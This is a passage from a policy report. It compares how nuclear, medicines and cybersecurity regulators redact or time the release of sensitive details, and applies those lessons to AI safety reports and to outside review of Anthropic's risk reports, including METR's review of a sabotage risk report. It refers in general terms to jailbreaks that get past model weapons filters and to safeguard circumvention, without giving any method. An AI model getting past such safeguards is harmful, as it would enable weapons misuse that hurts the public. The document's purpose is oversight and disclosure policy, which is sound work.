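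They can disclose a design's weaknesses before any reactor of that design is running. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint statement about the EPR, a French reactor design. They said its safety systems were not independent enough of the systems that control the plant in normal operation, so one failure might disable both. No EPR was running yet, and the statement described this serious weakness without including a wiring diagram that saboteurs could use. The designers changed the system. In December 2011 the British regulators gave the design interim approval with a public list of 31 unresolved issues, and they gave full approval a year later.

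The whole assessment took about five years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. AI regulators could copy the practice of publishing the regulator's verdict alongside the company's redacted report, but they would have to finish sooner.

### The spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, processes highly enriched uranium for the US Navy and dilutes some for power plants. Bomb makers could use the same material. Until 2004 the NRC dealt with the plant fairly openly. For example, it published its *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2003) in the Federal Register.

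In spring 2004 the Department of Energy's Naval Reactors office complained to the NRC in a classified letter about documents on the NRC's website. Barton (2007), the senior Republican on the House energy committee, and his colleague Ed Whitfield later explained in a letter that the documents, taken together, could weaken the plant's security. Lewis and colleagues describe the same puzzle problem in biology. In August 2004 the NRC adopted a policy of stamping all future correspondence about the navy work "Official Use Only", and it removed 1,740 documents from its public archive. The policy, which the NRC also stamped "Official Use Only", applied to BWX Technologies, a similar plant in Virginia, as well.

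The accident happened on 6 March 2006. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007), workers had drained the filters in an unused glovebox, an enclosed cabinet, so they could move it, but had not resealed the system tightly. During the next transfer, about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked into the cabinet and ran through its drains onto a floor with an elevator pit. Enough solution could have collected in the cabinet or the pit to start an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction, which would probably have killed at least one worker or made them acutely ill. Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the cabinet several times before, but supervisors assumed it was natural uranium from early tests.

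The company did not report the spill to the NRC within the required hour, but the agency soon began investigating. Klein (2007), the NRC's chairman, told Congress that Tennessee's radiation office had received the inspection report in June 2006 and that an NRC inspector had spoken to the mayor of Erwin. Congress and the general public did not learn of the spill for more than 13 months.

In February 2007 the NRC and the company settled. Their agreement, which later appeared in the NRC's *Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing* (2007), lists eight failures connected with the spill. It also lists other violations, such as two guards deliberately skipping a vehicle search, nuclear material being left unsecured or unattended on four dates, and the plant's defences falling short in a mock attack. The NRC agreed not to cite the company for any of them, and the company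 agreed to an outside assessment of its safety culture. The order gave anyone it harmed 20 days to request a hearing. But the NRC had stamped the order "Official Use Only", so the deadline passed in March before the public could know the order existed.

The accident became public because the law requires the NRC to report its most serious incidents to Congress every year. The NRC's *Draft Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* listed the site as "location withheld for security reasons". But it also named the uranium-blending process and gave the date the NRC licensed the building, which could have identified the plant to people who followed the industry. The final version, issued in April 2007, named Erwin and left those details out. The two descriptions of the accident are otherwise nearly identical, so NRC staff evidently thought the causes were safe to publish even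 while they wanted to hide the location.

The Associated Press reported the secrecy policy in May, according to CBS News, and leading members of the House energy committee from both parties wrote to the NRC in July. Klein conceded that in 2004 the agency had not explicitly considered whether the policy would take away the public's right to a hearing. One reason he gave for keeping the policy secret was that the paper contained a plan for telling people about the NRC's policy on public access.

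### What the NRC changed

In July 2007 the NRC published the order in full, because it revealed no current security problems, and gave people another 20 days to request a hearing. The NRC received six requests. At the end of August the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. From then on, staff would redact the sensitive passages in documents about the two companies and publish the rest.

The NRC (2007) announced in September that about 1,900 documents on the two companies written since the start of 2004 were not available to the public. It had also identified 60 licensing decisions and six orders that it could now release, some of them about other fuel plants. Facing South's *NRC public disclosure policy change* (2007) cites a newspaper's count of more than 12,000 withheld documents, which may be higher because it includes more facilities.

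The NRC also began to announce licensing changes at Erwin again. In October 2007 it announced that the company wanted to hold more uranium-235. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested a hearing, according to a reply from the NRC. In May 2008 the agency released redacted versions of old incident reports from the plant (NRC, 2008). The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2010) shows that it was again publishing orders against the company.

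Outsiders still had trouble getting some policy papers. Lyman (2012), in *UCS FOIA Finally Uncovers the NRC Staff’s Plan for Weakening Fissile Material*, reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had to file a records request for a paper on nuclear security, even though at least one commissioner had already advised the NRC to release it without its classified attachment.

### What carries over to AI

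Naval Reactors had a reasonable concern, and Barton and Whitfield agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security details. But the NRC withheld almost everything about the navy work when it should have withheld only the passages that could help a thief. The order shows that a document can report a security failure without giving an attacker much help. It disclosed that the plant had fallen short in a mock attack but not how, and the NRC published it without redactions.

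Despite the secrecy, the company fixed the hazard at Erwin. It removed the glovebox and filled the pit with concrete, and the NRC carried out three reviews before letting that part of the plant restart. But the public lost the chance to question the settlement. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007), Representative Bart Stupak complained that the NRC still hadn't clearly explained why it sought no fine. An expert regulator with full access may fix a danger and still be too lenient with the company, so its access can't fully replace public detail.

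One case can't show how often this happens, and a hearing might not have changed the settlement. It is also hard to know whether the secrecy prevented an attack, because a theft that nobody attempts leaves no evidence. An industrial accident is also easier to describe safely than many AI failures. Knowing that workers didn't reseal a filter doesn't help anyone steal uranium, but an exact account of a jailbreak may let readers repeat it.

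AI oversight has only part of what the nuclear system relies on. The EU's AI Office comes closest to an expert regulator with full access, but it is short of staff and time, and the three American states with frontier AI laws have no such regulator. Developers in those states don't need a licence to release a model, so there is no licensing hearing where opponents can read the secret evidence.

AI's redaction categories are also less settled than nuclear ones. No public body has worked out which facts about a model belong under each of SB 53's grounds for redaction. Nuclear categories can last for decades because the physics doesn't change. A jailbreak may become harmless within weeks, so AI categories would need expiry dates.

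The failure at Erwin happened in the least settled category of withheld nuclear information, where staff relied on internal guidance that the public couldn't read. AI developers' own broad criteria for safety redactions have a similar weakness. Legislators could adopt the NRC's sworn statement without waiting for better categories. Developers would then have to explain under oath what harm each redaction prevents, which is much harder for a whole document than for a sentence.

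## How do medicines regulators separate trade secrets from safety data?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, makes companies justify each passage they redact. In its first year of publishing trial reports, it rejected 76% of the redactions companies proposed on commercial grounds, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). Regulators had previously treated most of these reports as commercial secrets, which gave doctors too favourable a picture of some drugs.

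### What the journals left out

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the regulator its laboratory and animal test results, details of how it makes the drug, and a clinical study report on each trial in people. Each study report sets out the trial's plan, statistical methods, results and side effects. It can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article about the same trial may be ten pages long.

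Companies wanted to keep full trial reports secret because trials are very expensive. A rival could copy a trial's design, work out what the company planned to develop next, or use the data to seek approval in a country that doesn't protect such data. Regulators mostly agreed to this secrecy, so doctors had to rely on the trials published in journals.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its staff's reviews of the drugs it approves. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used such reviews to find 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical literature for each trial.

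| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| **All** | **74** | **40** | **11** | **23** |

Of the 74 trials, 23 (31%) were never published. Of the 51 that were, 48 (94%) looked positive, but the FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, all 12 drugs still beat a placebo, but the published results had made the average benefit look about a third larger than it was.

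The study couldn't show whether the negative trials went unpublished because researchers didn't submit them or because journals rejected them. The 11 trials published as if they were positive are a different problem, which readers could discover only by comparing each article with what the company had told the regulator.

### The fight over Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu to prepare for a pandemic, with Britain alone spending £424 million. They did so partly because they believed the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia, a conclusion that Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had endorsed in 2006. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that this conclusion depended on a paper pooling ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche, and that eight of them had never been published in full in a journal.

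The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, but they refused. Roche then sent only parts of the reports.

Another dispute helped the Tamiflu reviewers. In 2007, two Danish researchers asked EMA for trial reports on two slimming drugs, and EMA refused on commercial grounds. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies and closed the case in November 2010. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* explains that EMA has since said it doesn't consider trial data commercially confidential. EMA gave the reviewers parts of the Tamiflu trial reports in 2011, and Roche handed over full reports in 2013.

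The new review came out in 2014 and covered 46 trials of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused more nausea and vomiting. The review found no good evidence that Tamiflu kept people out of hospital. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia, but mostly in trials that accepted patients' own reports of it. In trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant. Readers need a trial's full report to see which form it used.

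The argument continued despite the reports. A 2015 analysis of individual patient data, indirectly funded by Roche, found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu who took the drug. But both sides could now argue about the same trials, which had been impossible while only Roche had the evidence.

### One redaction from claim to decision

Under Policy 0070, which EMA adopted in October 2014, the agency publishes trial reports without anyone having to request them. It published the first ones two years later. The policy now covers applications for new drugs and for major new uses of existing ones, but not for generic copies. A company can redact information as commercially confidential only if it isn't already public and its disclosure may harm the company's legitimate economic interest.

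Suppose a company applies to sell a new heart drug. One paragraph of a trial report describes the company's own chemical recipe for measuring the drug in blood and notes that 14% of the samples spoiled and gave no result. The company wants to black out the whole paragraph.

To propose a redaction, the company highlights the paragraph and fills in a row of a justification table. According to Covington's *EMA publishes proactive disclosure guidance* (2016), the company has to cite the relevant part of the policy, say what is innovative about the information, and explain exactly how disclosure would harm it. It should also limit the redaction to particular words or figures. The company can send EMA a sample beforehand to find out whether the claim is likely to succeed.

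Under EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018), the agency checks by day 10 that the table is complete and that the company hasn't pasted the same vague reason into every row. It then considers the reasons themselves. If it finds them inadequate, it can ask once for a better explanation. The company usually has five to seven days to reply, and loses the claim if it doesn't.

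EMA responds by day 47. In this example, it would probably accept part of the claim. The company could keep the recipe secret, since details of laboratory methods are the clinical information EMA most often lets companies redact. It would struggle to redact the number of spoiled samples, because readers need that number to judge whether the results are reliable. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* notes that such information may not qualify as confidential.

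If the company agrees, it sends a final version by day 74 and EMA publishes it by day 84. If it disagrees, EMA issues a formal decision, and the company can ask the EU's General Court to annul it and to suspend it in the meantime. While the court considers the suspension request, EMA publishes the report with the disputed passage still blacked out. This largely answers the AI developers' objection that a court can't undo a wrongful disclosure, because the passage stays secret until a judge has looked at the case, and the public can read the rest of the report without waiting.

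EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) confirms that the agency doesn't publish its conclusions on proposed redactions, so readers never see its reasoning. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their reasons for redactions to the public, but no official routinely checks those reasons.

### How many claims survive

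In the policy's first year, companies made 454 claims of commercial confidentiality in reports from 54 applications. EMA accepted 109 and rejected 345, often for more than one reason.

| Reason for rejection | Claims |
|---|---|
| The justification was insufficient | 216 |
| The information was already public | 172 |
| The information had no innovative feature | 61 |
| Disclosure was in the public interest | 57 |
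| The justification was irrelevant | 50 |

Half of the rejected claims concerned information that was already public. EMA cited the public interest in only about one in six rejections, so most of them would have failed without it. If AI developers make similar claims, the official review that Hattingh proposed may restore more text than his public-interest limit would.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted commercial redactions on 134 of about 1.3 million pages, or 0.01%. These redactions covered details such as a drug's exact composition, laboratory methods and future development plans.

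The high rejection rate doesn't prove that companies were trying to hide bad results. The procedure was new, and companies had little to lose by claiming too much, since the worst outcome was a refusal. Companies later claimed less. In the first year, 28 of 54 applications included a commercial claim. *Transparency*, a presentation by an EMA official (Quigley, 2023), reports that only seven of the 46 Covid-19 applications published in 2022 included one, and that EMA accepted claims in three.

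Companies may have learned to make only valid confidentiality claims, or to write reports with fewer secrets in them. A Janssen official quoted in Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* advised companies to leave sensitive information out when writing reports. AI developers can avoid redaction rules in the same way, and more easily than drug companies, whose trial reports follow an international format and whose regulators can withhold approval if they find a gap.

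Privacy redactions removed far more safety information than commercial ones. Trial reports include case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients who died or had serious side effects. In 38 of the first 54 applications, the reports contained narratives that could identify someone, and in 27 of those the companies blacked them out completely. EMA comments on companies' methods for protecting patients' identities but doesn't formally approve them. It now tells companies not to remove whole narratives by default.

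### The Court of Justice and the burden of proof

People can also request trial reports under the EU's Regulation 1049/2001. PTC Therapeutics went to court to stop EMA from releasing a requested trial report on Translarna, a drug for muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health did the same for toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. EMA had redacted some passages, but the companies wanted the courts to presume that the entire reports were confidential.

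Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, largely supported PTC's position, but the Court did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises its rulings of 22 January 2020. An agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it doesn't have to, and it can always examine the document itself. A company that objects to release must explain what the data are, what they are for, and how releasing them would foreseeably harm it. A general warning that rivals might misuse the data isn't enough.

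PTC lost partly because it hadn't told EMA, before the agency made its decision, which passages would harm the company. The Court judges such a decision by the information the agency had at the time, so a company can't wait until a lawsuit to give its reasons.

The rulings allow the EU's AI Office to examine safety reports passage by passage, as EMA does, but don't require it to. They differ sharply from the American ruling on the Boeing 737 MAX, in which the court accepted that redaction would leave only meaningless fragments.

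### Canada and the United States

Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, also asked Health Canada for trial reports on three vaccines and two flu drugs. The department refused to share them unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 a federal court found that demand unreasonable.

Canada's regulations changed the next year. Clinical information in an application for a drug or medical device now generally stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision, and the department publishes it after redaction. There are exceptions for information that the company didn't use to support its application and for tests and methods that only that company uses. The second exception is narrow in medicine, where most trials use standard measures, but a similar exception for AI could cover much of a safety report, because developers invent many of their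 own tests.

EMA and Health Canada are trying out a shared procedure in which one agency reviews the redactions and both publish the result. AI regulators could save work the same way, since developers release the same model in many countries.

The FDA has been slower to publish companies' trial reports. It ran a voluntary pilot in 2018 that was open to up to nine drugs, but only one company took part. The FDA also kept its rejection letters secret, so companies explained the rejections in their own words. In a 2015 study, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and found that the companies had mentioned only 14% of the FDA's points. In seven letters, the FDA reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this in its press release.

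In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs it hadn't approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and personal details. An AI regulator or testing institute could publish its objections to a developer's safety case in the same way, which would let readers check the developer's summary of those objections.

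### Where the comparison with AI fails

EMA can publish so much because trial reports rarely help anyone cause harm, so it considers what a competitor would gain from a passage and never has to consider misuse by terrorists. Its procedure would suit the intellectual property redactions in Anthropic's February report, but Anthropic attributed more of the marked gaps to public safety than to intellectual property, and medicines regulators have little experience testing public safety claims.

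Redaction mistakes are also easier to repair in medicine than in AI safety. In 2017 EMA published a document with redactions that readers could see through. A member of the public noticed the next day, and EMA removed the file within 48 hours of publication. It judged the risk to patients' privacy negligible. If an AI safety report exposed a working protocol for making a pathogen, two days would be far too long to leave it public.

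Drug companies have protections other than secrecy. Patents stop rivals from copying a drug, and EU law bars rivals from relying on the company's trial data for several years after approval. EMA also watermarks every page with a notice that nobody may use the document to support another application. An AI company can usually start using a rival's new testing method as soon as it reads about it, so a developer may have a stronger case for keeping a method secret than a drug company has for keeping a trial secret.

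The work also takes staff and time. EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and except for Covid-19 products it did not resume until September 2023. An 84-day review would be slow for AI, because Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months. But the first 54 drug applications averaged about 24,000 published pages each, while Anthropic's February report had about 100, so a regulator could probably review the report's five commercial redactions in days. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, suggested a system that would take less work, in which EMA would examine redactions only when someone requested the document. That might suit an AI regulator with few staff, provided that developers marked every redaction so readers knew what to request.

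## How does cybersecurity time the release of dangerous details?

Security researchers constantly have to consider whether publishing details of a software flaw will help an attacker, a question medicines regulators seldom face. They usually delay publication to give the maker time to fix the flaw, but set a date on which they will publish the details even if it hasn't been fixed.

### From private report to public detail

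Security researchers time the release of details through a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture lets an attacker take over a phone. The countdown to publication starts when she privately sends the maker a technical description, often with a short program that proves the flaw is real. The maker confirms the flaw, writes and tests a fix, called a patch, and sends it to users. After they have had some time to install it, she publishes the details so that others can check the patch and look for similar flaws.

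If she can't reach the maker, or if many companies use the same code, she can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced the same limit. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair needs "hard changes", for example to a technical standard. Before publishing, it tells trusted people who can help fix the flaw, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure that it believes are at risk.

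Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, follows a *90+30 policy*. It gives the product's maker 90 days to release a patch, then usually waits 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details.

| Case | Time allowed for a patch | Details come out |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, ordinary flaw | 45 days | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, patch on day 47 | 90 days | Day 77 |
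| Project Zero, patch on day 100 after the maker asked for more time | 104 days | Day 120 |
| Project Zero, no patch | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, attackers already using the flaw, patch on day 5 | 7 days | Day 35 |

If a software maker patches a flaw on day 83, the details stay private until day 113, but if it never patches, they become public on day 90. The rule therefore exposes the users of slow makers sooner, which gives makers a reason to patch quickly.

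Google Project Zero (2019) explains that attackers take patches apart to find out what they fixed, so withholding the details even just after a patch mostly handicaps defenders, who have less time for such work.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

For more than a decade before they set deadlines, Google's researchers let makers choose when to publish the details of a flaw. Many patches took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, makers had patched 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws that Google's Project Zero team counted under its deadline. The team had extended a deadline beyond its normal rules in only ten cases. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how fast the same makers would have worked without a deadline.

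In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate how public disclosure affected the chance that a maker would release a patch at any given moment, if it hadn't already done so. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For example, if makers had a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw that the public didn't know about, 64% of such flaws would still have no patch after 45 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, only 32% would. An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

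However, nobody assigned flaws to publicity or secrecy at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the data, which it dates to 2001–2003, and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes makers patch faster. A simple plot can also mislead, because makers patch severe flaws faster, as Arora and colleagues found. If researchers tended to report the worst flaws privately, private reporting would look faster even if publicity sped up patching. The study is also old, and it measures the effect of disclosure, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of disclosure.

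A faster patch also helps only the people who receive it. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws, finds that earlier disclosure didn't necessarily lead to earlier repair, and describes a "last-mile" problem in getting patches developed and installed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites one study in which 26.4% of security issues had no patch 30 days after disclosure. In another, covering 1,396 reports about Python packages, developers fixed 41% of the flaws only after the public, including attackers, could read about them, with a median delay of two months.

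### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists before publishing the details. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It withholds technical details until the usual date. Tim Willis (2025), who announced the trial, called the early notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

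The alert is meant for companies in the middle of a supply chain. A chip designer may finish a patch weeks before the phone makers that use its chips pass the patch on to customers. If the phone makers know that someone has reported a flaw, they can ask the designer about it and prepare.

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 open flaws within their deadlines, six overdue and 57 closed. The median time to close a flaw was 42 days, and only three took more than 90, though the open flaws may include some of the slowest. One of the trial's main purposes was to measure how long patches take to reach users' devices, but the page listed the date a patch first protected a device as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws, so the results so far are limited.

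In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that announcing a flaw without indicating its severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The November list is a partial answer to the second objection, because five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Project Zero had reported three of them in March.

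Announcing that a flaw exists can help attackers find it, even if the announcement gives no details. In the forum thread *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw noted that a small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security. Attackers who know a flaw exists can watch for the change that repairs it, work out the flaw from that change, and try to exploit it before people update. The same announcement about a product as large as Android narrows the search very little.

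### Reporting within hours in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines for telling the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 makers of hardware and software have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

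The duty covers products already on the market, including those the maker no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. But it applies only to flaws the maker knows about, and makers don't have to search their old products for them, so a company that never looks will have less to report.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The national team normally passes them straight on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the team may wait. The danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and limits on how the other teams handle the report must be insufficient to remove the danger. One of four further conditions must also apply:

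| Reason for waiting | When the wait ends |
|---|---|
| The maker expects to have a repair or other protection within 72 hours | After 72 hours at the latest |
| The report contains enough to build an attack | When a protection is available |
| The other teams can protect people with only part of the report | When a protection is available |
| The team is acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure | When the delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |

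In exceptional cases, a maker can also limit what ENISA sees at first. The agency then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns in general terms, the general nature of the attack, and that someone has claimed a security reason for withholding the rest. Lawmakers have thus separated a report's existence from its content, much as Project Zero does, but for readers inside government.

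Only the first reason has a fixed time limit. The second could justify waiting indefinitely if no protection ever becomes available, subject only to the general rule that a delay must be strictly necessary. This matters little for most software, because the maker can nearly always offer a patch or advise users to switch something off.

### When regulators hide the names

American electricity regulators considered publishing more about security failures but later decided to publish less. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation enforces cybersecurity standards for the power grid and files a notice of each penalty with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. For years, the public versions of these notices described the violations but hid the names of the utilities.

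The withheld names sometimes became public anyway. In 2018 a records request revealed that Pacific Gas and Electric was the utility that had paid $2.7 million after a contractor left data about its systems exposed online. In 2019 journalists identified Duke Energy as the company facing a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

In August 2019 staff at the two bodies proposed to reverse the arrangement. They would publish the utility's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty, and keep the description of the violation confidential. But in September 2020, after receiving comments, they decided to treat the entire notice as confidential.

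Utilities had argued that naming a violator helps attackers choose a target, especially if the notice also identifies the standard the company broke. Grid equipment can take a long time to repair or replace, so the weakness may still exist after the notice is published. Utilities also report many of their own violations, and some might report fewer if each one brought bad press. Supporters of the 2019 proposal replied that customers pay for a utility's security and can't press it to improve without knowing that it failed. Without names, penalties also don't hurt a company's reputation, and outsiders can't spot repeat offenders.

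The utilities' concern about combining details is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding everything. An attacker needs to know both which utility is weak and how. The old notices described some of the weakness without naming the utility, the 2019 proposal would have named the utility but revealed little about the weakness, and the 2020 decision withheld both from the public. The regulators could have withheld each name only until they confirmed that the utility had corrected the violation, much as Project Zero waits for a patch. The confidentiality label expires after five years unless officials renew it, but that date doesn't depend on when the utility fixes the problem.

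### What could a deadline for AI attach to?

The software rules would work almost unchanged for a prompt that gets past the weapons filter of a model hosted by its developer. The developer can repair the filter for every user at once, so users don't need 30 days to install a fix. Other developers might need that time to test whether the same prompt works on their models, and if it does, they may need much longer. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected processors from several makers.

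The workaround in the invented virology test is different because no patch can make it safe to publish. The developer may stop its model from revealing the workaround, but anyone who reads it in a report doesn't need the model to find it. Developers also can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw even when the maker refuses to fix it, which would be a bad rule for the workaround. The team argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws has little short-term effect on what attackers can do. Its reports usually reveal only one part of an attack, and people with the skill to complete it could generally find another flaw. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. By contrast, a working jailbreak or an expert protocol may leave an attacker little to work out, and the protocol can't be patched.

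AI safety reports also lack the threat of outside publication that backs a deadline in cybersecurity. A software maker can't stop an outside researcher from publishing, but the people who find the weaknesses in an AI safety report are usually the developer's own staff or testers who have signed confidentiality agreements. If the developer misses a deadline it set for itself, nobody else is free to publish unless a law or the testers' contracts give them that right.

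A deadline could still apply to information that is safe to release. A developer could announce within a week that it had confirmed a serious weakness, giving the date, the model and the type of safeguard. Attackers would rarely gain much from this, since Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The developer would need to be more careful if the announcement pointed to one narrow, little-known tool, as with the small open-source project.

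The developer could also publish the dates when it learned of and fixed each weakness. Anthropic's February report omitted how long privately found jailbreaks took to fix. A table like Project Zero's would have shown this without describing any of the jailbreaks.

A deadline for explaining a failure is reasonable once the repair is complete. Anthropic closed the contractor gap in its weapons filters in April 2026 but disclosed it only on 14 August. Under a rule like Project Zero's, the explanation would have been due by the end of May, at least ten weeks earlier. Anthropic also had to search the conversations for misuse, which could justify some delay, but it could have announced the gap first and published the search results later.

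For hazards that nobody can repair, developers could have deadlines for sharing the details with particular groups. A developer might have 72 hours to tell an authority that can protect the information, and a few weeks to tell other developers and specialists who could reduce the danger. The public would learn when these groups had been told and whether any protection existed. The workaround itself would stay secret until a set date, when someone would reconsider whether to release it. If the public entry still read "no protection available" when the developer released its next model, journalists and lawmakers could ask why it had gone ahead.

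## Can an outside reviewer vouch for what the public cannot see?

Outsiders who read the withheld parts of an AI safety report can usually publish little more than a judgement on them, because of their confidentiality agreements.

A reviewer's judgement can stand in for the missing text only if the reviewer has read all of it and knows enough to see what it implies. The reviewer must also be able to criticise the developer without losing money or future work, and be free to publish the criticism. The reviewer should have a duty to state whether any redaction is material, meaning that the hidden content would change an informed reader's view of the risk. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a reviewer who reports no problem found none or chose not to mention it.

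A clean verdict is more reassuring when the reviewer is more likely to expose a problem. Suppose one report in ten hides something material. If the reviewer would expose nine in ten of those reports, a report with a clean verdict has about a 1% chance of hiding something, down from 10%. If the reviewer would expose only half of them, the chance is about 5%. If the reviewer would never complain, the chance stays at 10%, however distinguished the reviewer is.

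METR has the longest public record to test. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of single chapters from them, between October 2025 and November 2026.

### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

In section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and promises only to "work toward" making it routine. The policy requires a full review only if a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

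A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A report counts as significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions.

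Anthropic's own people apply both tests. The second is met if any one of four parties thinks it is: the chief executive, the responsible scaling officer (who runs the policy), the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. All of them can read the full report, so they may find it hard to imagine how the public version looks to someone who can't. Anthropic also relies on the 200 or more employees who see unredacted reports to object if the public version tells readers too little.

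The first test leaves out a lot because it covers only automated research. Half of the marked gaps counted in Anthropic's February report were in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Even if those gaps had made the chapter impossible to judge, the policy wouldn't have required a review until a model crossed the research threshold. The trust can ask for a review at any time but doesn't have to.

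Anthropic may be close to that threshold. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The doubling that the policy requires is within that range, so Anthropic could defend either a yes or a no when it publishes its own answer, as it has promised to do.

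Once a full review begins, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Besides assessing the report's evidence and reasoning, the reviewer answers four questions about the redactions:

1. What is their general nature and scope?
2. Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gave for them?
3. Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency?
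4. Are any of them material to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The fourth question is too narrow because it covers only redactions that were material to a disagreement. A reviewer might agree with a conclusion only because of a passage the public can't see. Readers would need to know that just as much, but the reviewer could answer the question truthfully without mentioning it.

### Five redactions and one verdict

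METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the four questions to the February report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found five redactions, each with a footnote in the public version. Readers with only the public text could not have known whether the footnotes marked every redaction.

Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR accepted the label, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The distinction would matter more under California's SB 53, which allows redactions for trade secrets but doesn't mention commercial sensitivity.

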